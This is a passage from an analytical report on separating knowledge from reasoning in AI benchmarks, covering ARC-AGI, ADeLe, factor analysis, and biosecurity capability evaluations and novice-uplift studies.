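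ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, has puzzles with more steps and interacting rules than the first version. People take about 300 seconds per puzzle, up from 30. Between two and ten people tried each puzzle, and at least two solved it. The Foundation therefore describes the test as fully solvable by humans, though a typical person might not solve every puzzle.

The winner of the 2025 contest solved 24% of the puzzles at $0.20 each. Google's Gemini 3 Pro solved 31% at $0.81 each, or 54% at $31 each when an outside program made it repeatedly check and improve its answers. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen won the next contest with 91.25%, in results released on 4 December 2026. Three other teams passed 85%.

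ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of small games on a 64-by-64 grid. Nobody tells the player what the controls do or how to win. Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the ARC Prize Foundation considered a game for inclusion only if at least two of them finished it.

The score for a level depends on how many actions the player needs:

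level score = (human actions / model actions)².

If the human figure for a level is 10 actions, a model that takes 20 scores 25% and one that takes 100 scores 1%. The human figure is roughly the middle result among people who completed the level. It excludes everyone who got stuck, so it is harder to match than a typical person's performance.

The best model at launch, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. That spring, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 still scored below 1%, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*. The later scores below come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from September, and from Faisal. These scores depend heavily on the harness, the software that controls what a model sees and remembers between moves. In the standard harness, a model keeps only the notes it writes. A provider adapter also preserves the model's earlier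 reasoning and compresses long histories.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | not given |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

GPT-6 Astra's two runs on the 55-game test set cost about $26,000 and $19,000, or roughly $475 and $340 per game. The Foundation paid its human testers up to $140 for a session of about nine games, plus $5 for each game they solved, which comes to about $20 per game at most.

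OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the same effect in an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level, but Sol finished all six levels once it could keep its reasoning and compress its history. Many of the early failures were probably failures of memory. The standard harness treats all developers alike, which helps in comparing models, but the adapter scores are a fairer comparison with people, who can remember their recent reasoning.

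### Rules stated in the question

KOR-Bench, which Kaijing Ma and colleagues released in 2024, gives the solver a rule to apply instead of one to discover. It has 125 rules covering operations, logic, ciphers, puzzles and imaginary worlds, with ten questions on each. A question in this style might define a ◇ b as 2a + b and ask for 3 ◇ (1 ◇ 4). Since 1 ◇ 4 is 6, the answer is 3 ◇ 6, or 12. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model trained to reason at length, scored 73%, compared with 58% for GPT-4o.

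A new symbol has no familiar meaning to confuse a model, unlike the digits in an altered arithmetic problem. The questions are entirely in text, so a model doesn't have to interpret a picture. But they test only whether a model can apply a rule, while an ARC puzzle also tests whether it can discover one. Knowledge can still help, because a new cipher often works much like an old one, so a model that has practised many ciphers can reuse its methods.

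### Puzzles that a program can make harder

Researchers can write a program that generates puzzles at any level of difficulty, rather than writing each one by hand. *Truly Assessing Fluid Intelligence of Large Language Models through Dynamic Reasoning Evaluation* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) does this for 36 kinds of grid puzzle. In one kind, a shape moves by 1 to 30 cells. A model that has found the rule should manage a long move as well as a short one, but models of early 2025 tended to do worse as the puzzles became more complex. Some of that decline may come from slips in applying the rule, since harder versions often have more steps.

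Jiang and Zhai (2026) argue in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* that a model has mastered a rule only if it applies the rule correctly at every problem size and in every equivalent wording. Their program puts between 4 and 1,024 people in a line and describes each pair of neighbours in a shuffled list of sentences, such as "Amy is in front of Bob". The model must say whether the person at one end is in front of the person at the other. A second version of each question reshuffles the sentences and rewords some of them, so that "Amy is in front of Bob" becomes "Bob is behind Amy".

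They tested six models on 200 such pairs of questions at each of nine lengths, then replaced "in front of" and "behind" with "left" and "right" in a second version. The table gives accuracy on the first version.

| Model | Front/behind | Left/right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94.1% | 80.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 93.1% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 81.4% | 86.2% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 75.9% | 79.1% |
| GPT-5-mini | 70.0% | 70.5% |
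| Qwen3.5-9B | 55.6% | 64.2% |

The logic is identical in both columns, but Qwen3.5-27B moves from third place to first and GPT-4.1 drops from second to fourth. GPT-4.1 answered "yes" to 78% of the left/right questions, although "yes" was right only half the time. On the second version of the left/right questions, GPT-5 returned to first place with 90.0%. The order of the sentences and the direction of the comparisons can therefore change which model scores highest.

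Paired questions also expose lucky answers. With 1,024 people in line, GPT-4.1 averaged 73% accuracy over the "front" and "behind" versions but got both right only 57% of the time. If getting one version right had been unrelated to getting the other right, it would have got both right about 53% of the time.

Longer lines don't necessarily need more reasoning, however. The question concerns only the two ends, so a model that finds one sentence placing Amy in front of somebody can conclude that she is at the front. Jiang and Zhai acknowledge this shortcut. They also ran the six models with reasoning switched off or at a minimum. When they let a newer model, GPT-5.4, reason at length, its accuracy on lines of up to 1,024 people rose from 77% to 99.9% on the first version and from 83% to 99.4% on the second. The changes in ranking are a reason for caution about quick answers, but they may be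 much smaller among models that reason first.

### Familiarity with the format

A test with new puzzles can still reward practice on similar ones. When the ARC Prize Foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think on ARC-AGI-2, it supplied grids of numbers without mentioning ARC or colours. The model's chain of thought still labelled 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours ARC uses in its pictures.

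This is strong evidence that the model had seen ARC material in training. It is weaker evidence of how much the material helped, since the colour code also appears in public programs and discussions. Chollet and colleagues couldn't measure the benefit or tell whether the training was deliberate. They are more worried that a developer could have a model invent puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and learn from them, perhaps millions of times, without needing any leaked puzzles. A private puzzle would then be new but close to something the model had practised, like the fifty-first party problem for a student who has done fifty.

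How far such practice carries over depends on the training. Jiang and Zhai trained Qwen3.5-9B on correct answers to ordering questions in vocabularies other than front/behind. It reached 100% on the relations it had practised but stayed at about 55% on front/behind, so a model can score perfectly on a practised format and still be close to guessing on the same problem in other words. Reinforcement learning, again without front/behind vocabulary, raised the front/behind score to 81%. The two methods used different data and amounts of training, so the comparison doesn't show which is better in general.

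The Foundation responded by changing the format. ARC-AGI-3 has 110 private games and only 25 public ones. The public games are easier and intentionally different, so high scores on them mean little. NVIDIA (2026) reported that its agent software raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30% to 100%. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (Banwait, 2026) lists this result among self-reported scores on the public set.

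Developers could still have trained their models on games of their own that resemble the private ones, and outsiders can't check whether they did. Such training might explain part of the rise from under 1% to over 60% in six months. It can't by itself explain the 37-point gap between GPT-6 Astra's two scores, because the same model produced both. Many people have also had practice, from years of playing video games.

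### High scores from many attempts

The limit of two answers per ARC puzzle does little to restrict search, because a solver can check thousands of rules against the example pairs before it answers. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger built a program with no neural network that searches for rules in this way. It solved 13% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, using about 30 seconds of processor time and $0.000035 per puzzle. By contrast, the outside program that raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 31% to 54% multiplied the cost by 38. It is therefore hard to tell how a solver reached its score without knowing the cost.

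ARC-AGI-3 is less open to this objection because every move counts against the player. The Foundation also tried to reject levels that random play would win more than once in 10,000 attempts, though it is more lenient with the opening levels. GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels, which rules out blind trial and error in the game itself.

Thinking doesn't count as an action, though, so a model can still compare many plans before each move. ARC Prize found that Astra wrote down each game's rules in its own compact notation and used it to plan. In the standard harness, raising Astra's reasoning effort from medium to maximum increased its score from 38.6% to 62.7%. It also cut the cost of the run from about $48,000 to $26,000, because the model needed fewer moves. Some of the extra thinking was probably search, but search could help only after the model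 had worked out the game's rules correctly. *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (2026) adds that a model can match human efficiency without forming or revising the same ideas as a person.

### Visual habits

People see shapes at once, while a model may receive the same grid as rows of numbers. The first row of the green L in the example puzzle becomes "0, 0, 3, 0, 0", and most people would find the puzzle much harder in that form. A model could fail such a test because it reads grids badly, even if it reasons well.

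Wang, Huang and colleagues tested this on three sets of puzzles similar to ARC. They had a model describe each picture in words without seeing the others, then solve the puzzle using both the descriptions and the pictures. Scores rose substantially. When a stronger model wrote the descriptions, a weaker one came close to the stronger model's own score. The researchers also read the models' reasoning and attributed about 80% of failures to misread pictures. They credit the whole improvement to better perception, but that claim is too strong, because a good description also picks out what might matter, which is part of solving the puzzle.

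Other evidence is weaker. Banwait gave Gemini 3.1 Pro the first level of one ARC-AGI-3 game as numbers, and it used 200 to 300 actions without finishing. With a picture, it needed 12 to 24, but this was a single trial. Yang and colleagues found that adding pictures to number grids hardly helped and sometimes hurt, though their models may have been bad at reading pictures.

The Foundation replies that perception isn't the obstacle in ARC-AGI-3. With a harness built at Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97% on a variant of one game while receiving the grids in the usual format, though it stayed at 0% on another game. But the harness let the model use code to examine past grids, so it may have helped with reading them as well as with strategy. The near-perfect scores of late 2026 are better evidence for the Foundation's view, at least for the best models. Poor perception can make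 a model's reasoning look worse than it is, but it can't explain a high score.

### Predicting useful work

Most useful work requires factual knowledge, which these tests deliberately leave out. Model B, which reasoned well but had gaps in its knowledge, could do well on ARC and still correctly answer only 24% of the questions that required six facts and two steps.

A system can also do well on ARC and be useless for anything else. Chollet and colleagues describe a neural network with 7 million parameters, about a thousandth the size of a small language model, that solved 45% of ARC-AGI-1 after training only on such puzzles. Conversely, GPT-5.6 Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture, an old problem about networks, but scored badly on ARC-AGI-3. Its score tripled when OpenAI changed two settings, so the low score is better evidence of poor measurement than of an inability to reason about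 simple games.

The Foundation's main reply is that ARC-AGI-1 identified the first reasoning models in late 2024, before they became widely useful for programming. That is one success involving a large change in how models work, so it doesn't show that a difference of a few points on ARC predicts which of two current models will do a job better.

The Foundation also argues that models reason well only in fields they know, and that human reasoning has no such limit. The second claim is too strong. In Schraagen's cola experiment, experienced researchers from other fields still reasoned in good form but designed much weaker studies than the specialists did. If people's reasoning depends on knowledge too, a test that needs little prior knowledge can't by itself predict how well people or models will work in a specialised field.

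Faisal reports that the Foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas rather than applying known ones. That would make the test more like research, but judging whether an idea is new requires knowing what the model was trained on.

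## Splitting scores into knowledge and reasoning by statistics

Writing a new test is slow, and models soon adapt to its format. Researchers can instead analyse models' scores on existing benchmarks. Psychologists have done this with people's test results for over a century, mostly by factor analysis, a method for finding a few abilities that could explain the scores on many tests.

### One factor behind many benchmarks

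Suppose that models that do well on one test also tend to do well on the others. One explanation is a common factor, something that all the tests draw on and that models have in different amounts. In the simplest version, a model's score on a test, measured in standard deviations from the average, is

score = loading × factor + remainder.

A test's loading is the strength of its link to the factor, and the rest of the score is specific to that test. Two tests with loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 on the same factor should correlate at 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72. Researchers look for the loadings that best reproduce all the correlations between tests, and add more factors if one isn't enough.

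Studies of language models keep finding one large factor that accounts for most of the variation in scores. In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2023) estimated its share at 65.6% across 12 tests. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reported 75% for 156 models on ten benchmarks, and *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reported 90% for 19 models on five benchmarks.

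Some results also suggest more than one factor. Ilić and Gignac found a second, weaker factor shared by tests of knowledge and of reading and writing. In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026), the first component explained almost 70% of the variation, but up to three components were larger than random data would produce. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* reports a correlation of only 0.04 between a programming benchmark and MMLU-Pro, a test of difficult general knowledge. In 2023, Burnell and colleagues found three factors, which they interpreted as reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2026), Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues think that Burnell's results differ from Ilić and Gignac's mainly because the two studies included different models.

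A large common factor can reflect differences in developers' spending rather than one underlying ability. A developer with more money usually trains a larger model on more and better text, then gives it more reinforcement learning. If knowledge and reasoning each correlate at 0.9 with the developer's total spending and have nothing else in common, they will correlate with each other at 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. A single component will then account for (1 + 0.81)/2, or about 90%, of the variation in the two scores, but among models whose developers spent the same amount, the correlation will be zero. Similarly, shoe size and vocabulary are correlated in children because both increase with age.

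Even when researchers find two factors, the correlations among the tests don't determine what those factors are. Suppose knowledge (K) and reasoning (R) are uncorrelated and vary by equal amounts. Researchers could instead describe each model by its overall level, G = (K + R)/√2, and its leaning towards knowledge, D = (K − R)/√2. G and D are also uncorrelated, and they reproduce the correlations among the tests exactly as well as K and R do. Statisticians call this an identification problem. Collecting more data of the same kind can't solve it, because both descriptions predict the same data.

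Researchers therefore have to name factors by looking at which tests go together, and the names can be misleading. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* describes one end of its second component as reasoning because MATH, a set of competition math problems, and GPQA, a graduate-level science test, both lie there. But GPQA is difficult mainly because of the knowledge it requires, according to Zhou and colleagues' ratings of its questions.

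### How ADeLe rates questions and models

Zhou and colleagues decide in advance what each question demands, so they don't have to name factors afterwards. Their system, ADeLe ("annotated demand levels"), published in *Nature*, has 18 scales. Eleven cover general abilities, such as logical reasoning, quantitative reasoning, abstraction and recognising the limits of one's knowledge. Five cover knowledge of the natural, applied, formal and social sciences and of everyday life. The last two cover how unusual a question is and how long it takes, which can make it harder without requiring more ability. A separate figure gives the chance of guessing the answer.

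Each scale runs from 0, meaning no demand, to 5 or more. A level-3 question should require a group of about 1,000 people for a 95% chance that at least one answers correctly, and a level-4 question about 10,000. OpenAI's GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, producing 289,944 ratings. Fifteen models then answered the questions, with accuracy ranging from 10% for Babbage-002, an old, small model, to 84% for OpenAI's o1.

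To measure a model's ability on one scale, the researchers group questions by their level on that scale, leaving out any question rated higher on another scale. They fit an S-shaped curve to the share of right answers at each level, and the model's ability is the level at which the curve crosses 50%. In the paper's 2025 preprint, Meta's Llama-3.1-405B has an ability of 4.3 in the natural sciences and an accuracy of 62% on the questions used to measure it. Adding many copies of the hardest questions would push its accuracy below 40% but leave its ability at 4.3, because its success rate at each level would stay the same.

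The researchers can then compare a model's abilities with the demands of a question it has never seen. If a is the model's ability on a scale and d is the question's demand, each scale gets a value

s = 1 / (1 + e^(d − a)),

which is 0.5 when ability equals demand. The simplest prediction combines the 18 values with g, the chance of guessing:

P(correct) = [(s₁^r + s₂^r + … + s₁₈^r + g^r) / 19]^(1/r).

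When r = 1, this is an ordinary average. As r approaches 0, it becomes a geometric mean, which a single low value pulls down further. Of the three settings tested, r = 0.25 best distinguished the questions a model got right from those it got wrong.

A simple example of the formula has two scales, no guessing and a geometric mean. One invented question is which enzyme people with a rare disease lack. Another requires working out the seating plan for a dinner from eight rules about who may sit beside whom.

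| Question | Knowledge demand | Reasoning demand | Model with knowledge 5, reasoning 3 | Model with knowledge 3, reasoning 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enzyme | 4 | 1 | 80% | 51% |
| Seating plan | 1 | 4 | 51% | 80% |

On the enzyme question, the first model's values are 0.73 for knowledge and 0.88 for reasoning, and √(0.73 × 0.88) is 0.80. The two models would tie on a test with equal numbers of both kinds of question, but their profiles predict which questions each will get wrong.

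With 18 scales, however, averaging hides a serious weakness. If a model's value is 0.27 for reasoning and 0.98 on the other 17 scales, the geometric mean is 0.91, even though the model has only a 27% chance of meeting the reasoning demand. When r = 0, the formula's predicted success rates differ from the real ones by about 20 percentage points on average. For their main results, Zhou and colleagues used a random forest, a large set of decision trees that learns from a model's past answers how the demands combine. Its average error was about 1 percentage point on familiar tasks.

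### How well the ratings predict success

The table compares the random forest with three other ways of predicting whether a model will answer a question correctly. One uses only the words in the question, one is a small language model the researchers trained for this, and one uses GPT-4o's single rating of the question's difficulty. Each figure is the chance that the method ranks a question the model got right above one it got wrong, averaged over the 15 models with more weight on the stronger ones. Guessing would score 0.50.

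| Questions to predict | ADeLe ratings | Words in the question | Trained language model | One difficulty rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.73 |
| From new tasks | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| From new benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.69 | 0.70 |

ADeLe's largest advantage is over the word-based method on new benchmarks, where a predictor can't rely on similar wording in its training data. ADeLe also needs little compute once GPT-4o has rated the questions. Training the random forest for one model took four seconds on a laptop chip, while training the language model took 300 hours on a graphics processor.

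The last column shows that, on new benchmarks, a single difficulty rating achieves about four fifths of ADeLe's improvement over guessing. Most of ADeLe's predictive success there could therefore come from knowing how hard a question is, without knowing whether knowledge or reasoning makes it hard. Good predictions help someone decide whether to trust a model with a task, but they are only weak evidence that the 18 scales measure 18 separate abilities.

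### Knowledge and reasoning in the profiles

The ability profiles are consistent with the results of the training experiments on how models store facts. Across the 15 models, ability on the knowledge scales mostly increased with model size. Models that write a long chain of thought were stronger at logical and quantitative reasoning, picking out relevant information, and modelling what other people believe. Some of these gains appeared in models with only 7 billion parameters.

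Zhou and colleagues also rated benchmarks that other researchers had used to argue that language models can or can't reason. One 14-billion-parameter model from DeepSeek correctly answers nearly all of GSM8K's school mathematics problems. On OlymMATH, a set of olympiad problems, it scores 62% on the easy half and 13% on the hard half. These results are compatible because GSM8K's questions require little reasoning, while most of the hard olympiad problems require level 4 reasoning. GPQA's questions require knowledge up to the top levels, but most require reasoning at around level 3. GPQA Diamond, the harder subset that developers usually report, requires more knowledge and slightly less reasoning than the full test.

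Their reanalysis of *The Illusion of Thinking*, a widely discussed 2025 paper by Shojaee and colleagues, is more debatable. The paper tested models on puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs between pegs, and found that accuracy collapsed as the number of discs grew. Zhou and colleagues attribute the collapse mainly to the length of the task. Ten discs take at least 1,023 moves, so a model with a 99.9% chance of getting each move right would finish without an error only 36% of the time. But carrying out many steps correctly is also part of reasoning skill as this report defines it. ADeLe rates task length on a separate scale, so a model can have high reasoning ability on ADeLe and still fail at long derivations.

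### CAIMIRA and the 2025 definition of AGI

Two other projects also break performance into several abilities. Gor, Daumé and colleagues (2024), in *Do great minds think alike?*, compared about 70 AI systems with 155 experienced quiz players. They used 3,042 items from a quiz game in which each new clue makes the answer easier to guess. Their method, CAIMIRA, learns the skills from the pattern of right and wrong answers and from the text of the questions. For each item, it assigns a relevance to every skill, with the relevances adding up to 1, and predicts

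P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), where x = sum of relevance × (skill − difficulty).

Five skills were enough to account for the scores, and the researchers named them afterwards by checking which kinds of question each one mattered for. People did best at identifying someone or something from indirect clues that avoid names, which the paper calls abductive recall. Large models often beat people on questions about historical events, such as who died from a crossbow bolt while besieging a particular castle.

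These skills don't divide neatly into knowledge and reasoning. Abductive recall requires both inference and knowledge of the novel or myth behind the clues. Some of the human "players" were groups of up to 15 people, with their answers combined by majority vote, which can cancel out individual errors. The questions had been public since 2011, so models may have seen them in training, and the best models tested, such as GPT-4 Turbo, are now long out of date.

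CAIMIRA's formula also lets a strength make up for a weakness. If knowledge and reasoning are equally relevant, and a model is 3 points above the difficulty in one and 3 below in the other, the gaps cancel and the predicted chance of a correct answer is 50%. This suits a quiz question that a player can answer either by remembering or by working it out. But if a question requires both, such as a calculation that depends on a missing fact, and we treat the two gaps as independent chances of success, the prediction should be 0.95 × 0.05, or about 5%.

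*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) measures abilities with separate tests rather than extracting them from existing scores. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as matching the range and skill of a well-educated adult. It tests ten abilities, each worth 10 points, taken from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which grew out of the work on fluid and crystallized intelligence. One of the ten, general knowledge, covers facts that most educated people have come across. Another, on-the-spot reasoning, covers new problems that a person can't solve by habit alone, including those that require deduction, finding rules or planning.

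| Model | General knowledge | On-the-spot reasoning | All ten abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | 8 | 0 | 27 |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 9 | 7 | 57 |

On these figures, reasoning accounted for 7 of the 30 points gained between the two models and knowledge for only 1. But the scale stops at the level of an educated adult, and GPT-4 was already close to that level in knowledge. A model could learn far more specialised facts without gaining a point, so we can't tell from the table how much of a superhuman performance comes from breadth of knowledge.

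Critics have mostly objected to the total score. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that equal weights let a system earn points for speed even if it can't retain anything new. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) argues that general intelligence requires adequate performance in every area, and proposes averages that penalise low scores. With a geometric mean, GPT-5's total would be zero, because it scored zero for long-term memory storage. The individual scores matter more than any total for separating knowledge from reasoning.

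### Can the ratings be trusted?

ADeLe depends on ratings by a language model, GPT-4o, which might misjudge what a question requires. Five people rated a sample of the questions and discussed their differences until they reached a consensus. GPT-4o's agreement with them averaged 0.86 on an index where researchers usually consider 0.7 good. Replacing GPT-4o with DeepSeek-V3 hardly changed the predictions. GPT-4o was also one of the 15 models tested. Its answers were the easiest to predict, even when DeepSeek-V3 supplied the ratings.

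Large disagreements were rare. For one question about the results of fertilisation, the human raters rated the demand for applied science at 0 and GPT-4o rated it at 4. People and language models could also share a mistaken idea of what makes a question hard for a machine, which their agreement wouldn't reveal.

A rating describes what a question should require, which may not match how a particular model answered it. ADeLe would give the party problem the same rating for a beginner and for a student who has solved fifty like it. If a model had memorised thousands of solved logic puzzles, ADeLe would credit it with reasoning ability. The scale for unusual questions is meant to detect this, but GPT-4o can only estimate how common a question is and can't check what was in another model's training data.

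Another problem is that the demands are correlated. Ratings for abstraction correlate above 0.8 with two other scales, so few questions rate high on abstraction and low on either of those scales, or the reverse. Covering every combination of six levels on 19 scales would take 6¹⁹ questions, or about 600 trillion. Leaving out questions that have a higher demand on another scale helps only partly, because a question at level 4 in both knowledge and reasoning still counts towards both curves.

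Suppose all the level-4 questions in a collection are of this kind and a model gets half of them right. Both curves then pass through 50% at level 4, whether the model lacks facts, reasons badly or does a bit of both. This is the identification problem again: in the formula P(correct) = p^m × r^k, p and r can't be estimated separately if m and k always rise together, however many questions the collection contains.

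The collection also has few questions above level 5, and the best of the 15 models still often answered those correctly. Zhou and colleagues therefore have to extrapolate those models' curves, and they expect to extend the scales. The much stronger models of late 2026 would need harder questions.

### Changing one thing at a time

Researchers can often separate the explanations with an intervention, changing one possible cause while holding the others fixed. Supplying the missing facts, as in an open-book test, would raise the 50% score in the example above if the model mostly lacked knowledge, but would hardly change it if the model reasoned badly. The original scores are the same in both cases, so no analysis of them could distinguish the two.

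The same argument applies to claims about training. In Zhou and colleagues' study, models with a chain of thought had higher reasoning abilities, but they also differed from the other models in their training data and methods. Gekhman and colleagues removed those differences by switching thinking on and off in one model. Looping the same layers also removes them. Wang and colleagues' measurements of internal signals show only correlations.

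Researchers could also test ADeLe's ratings by supplying the required facts for two sets of questions, one rated high on knowledge and low on reasoning, and the other rated the reverse. If the ratings are right, scores should rise much more on the first set. A similar rise on the second set would suggest that the raters had mistaken missing knowledge for difficult reasoning.

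## Which dangerous tasks depend on knowledge and which on reasoning

Supplying or removing facts can also show what makes a model dangerous. If a model could help someone make a weapon only because it remembers rare information, its developer could reduce the danger by keeping that information out of the training data. If the model could work out the same information from ordinary science, filtering would help much less. AI companies' safety policies make a related distinction between helping people reproduce known weapons and helping them develop new ones, though the companies don't divide dangerous abilities into knowledge and reasoning.

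### Known and new threats in safety policies

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets separate thresholds for known and new chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the known-weapons threshold if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. It crosses the new-weapons threshold if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is now the main barrier to developing such weapons. Anthropic has in mind a team that has millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs but would otherwise have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists.

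OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels, High and Critical. A model is High in biology and chemistry if it gives novices meaningful help, compared with the tools of 2021, "that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats". It is Critical if it can "enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat vector", or if it can complete the whole production cycle without human intervention, even for a known threat. OpenAI requires strong safeguards before it releases a High model, and says it would halt development of a Critical one until it had specified adequate safeguards. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still described the framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

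A novice who wants to reproduce something known mainly lacks knowledge. Other people have already worked out the steps, so a model can help by recalling and explaining them. An expert who wants to make something new already has most of the relevant facts, but no document contains the missing steps.

The formula P(correct) = p^m × r^k shows how differently a novice and an expert would benefit from a model. Suppose a known task needs six facts and almost no inference. A novice who can find each fact 60% of the time succeeds 5% of the time, and a model that supplies each fact with 95% reliability raises this to 74%. Suppose a new task needs six facts and ten steps of inference. An expert who knows each fact with 95% probability and gets each step right 70% of the time succeeds 2% of the time. Perfect recall would raise this only to 3%, but getting each step right 90% of the time would raise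 it to 26%.

Real tasks fit this division only loosely. Reproducing known work takes reasoning whenever the instructions are incomplete or something goes wrong. A world-leading specialist has rare knowledge as well as good judgement, so a model might cross Anthropic's new-weapons threshold partly by recalling what a few hundred people know. Anthropic reworded that threshold in May 2026 to more closely match the threat it is worried about, according to Anthropic's (2026) record of updates. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* reports that the old version was about helping moderately resourced teams that already had expert support. The new version is more concrete because it specifies what the model would have to replace, but a model could do that with any mixture of recall and reasoning.

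OpenAI's High and Critical cybersecurity levels differ mostly in autonomy and in how hard the targets are, rather than in whether the attack is known or new. A model can be High because it automates the discovery and use of software vulnerabilities, including ones nobody knew about. To be Critical, it must do this without human help against many well-protected systems, or devise and carry out new attack strategies from only a general goal. The number of attempts also matters more in cybersecurity than in biology, because a program can try an attack on a copy of the target thousands of times. OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High, then announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in a later model.

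### What the Virology Capabilities Test measures

The evidence that models know enough biology to be dangerous comes largely from the Virology Capabilities Test, developed by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety. Its 279 questions, 172 of which need an image, cover practical laboratory problems, such as why an experiment failed. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) explains that the test leaves out explicitly hazardous material and measures relevant knowledge, not the ability to carry out an attack from start to finish.

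In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virologists on questions in their own specialties, according to the evaluation group METR (2026). The model scored about 44%, while the virologists, who could use the internet, averaged 22%. This comparison was stricter than the one on GPQA, where specialists lose points on questions outside their own fields.

The scoring may exaggerate the gap. Each question lists between four and ten statements, and an answer counts only if it selects all the true ones and no others. If a question has six statements and the judgements are independent, someone who judges each statement correctly 78% of the time gets 23% of the questions right, while someone who does so 87% of the time gets 43%. So a difference of nine percentage points in judging single statements could produce nearly the whole gap.

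Much of the model's advantage could come from rare practical knowledge. Over a career, a virologist learns what goes wrong in a few laboratories, while a model has read methods sections, manuals and online discussions from thousands. The virologists' low scores would also make sense if each question depends on a different piece of experience, much as a doctor's success on one medical case does little to predict success on the next. Most of the answers can't have been easy to look up, since the virologists had internet access.

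*Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) found that Code World Model, which Meta built for programming, scored roughly as well as human experts on the VCT and on a companion test about dangerous human pathogens. Developers have little reason to teach a programming model virology, so its knowledge of the subject probably came mostly from general training text. But practice with code might also have improved its troubleshooting, since finding a fault in a procedure is a bit like finding one in a program.

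Troubleshooting questions can't easily separate the two explanations. In ProtocolQA, another test used in that report, the model has to find errors introduced into published laboratory procedures. It may find an error by reasoning that a step can't work, or simply by remembering the original and noticing the change.

### Novices answering questions on a computer

A model that answers well is dangerous in a novice's hands only if the novice can get those answers and use them. Researchers use the term "uplift" for how much better people do at a task with a model's help than with ordinary resources.

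Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, measured how much language models helped novices on eight sets of computer-based tasks. Ten participants without scientific backgrounds answered written questions, alternating between tasks with and without models. Another 47, who had scientific backgrounds and could program, each typically did one longer task. Participants had up to 13 hours for some tasks. The table shows average scores.

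| Task | Novices without models | Novices with models | Experts without models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.2% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 31.0% |
| Programming task on DNA fragments | 16.7% | 77.8% | not given |
| Long-Form Virology | 58.2% | 53.4% | not given |

Overall, models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, a large effect of roughly 3.4 times. Zhang, Knight and colleagues describe novices with models as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio.

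The exception, Long-Form Virology, is the most informative row. The researchers gave every participant the published paper on which the task was based, and novices without models did as well as novices with them. This suggests that on such tasks the models had mainly been helping people find knowledge. The comparison is flawed, though, because the researchers accidentally left out part of the participants' instructions and didn't give the models the paper, and some models refused to help. The large gap on the programming task is probably due in good part to the models' ability to write working code, a skill that no single paper could have supplied.

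Models working alone often scored higher than novices using them. On a molecular biology test, the best model scored 49% alone, while novices with models scored 25%. These novices had access to better answers than they gave, so a weak result for assisted novices can reflect how people use a model as well as what the model can do.

### Novices in a real laboratory

In June 2025, OpenAI's head of safety systems expected some of o3's successors to reach the High level in biology (Fortune, 2025). A week later, the research organisation Active Site began testing whether existing models could help novices do real laboratory work. Earlier trials of this kind had involved at most ten people.

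In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading AI models with their safety filters turned off. Over eight weeks, participants had up to 39 four-hour sessions to work on five tasks that together modelled how researchers produce a virus from its genetic sequence. Staff told them the goals but not the methods.

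Only 4 of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6%). Among people with models, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of those without, a difference just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. People with models were also further along at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

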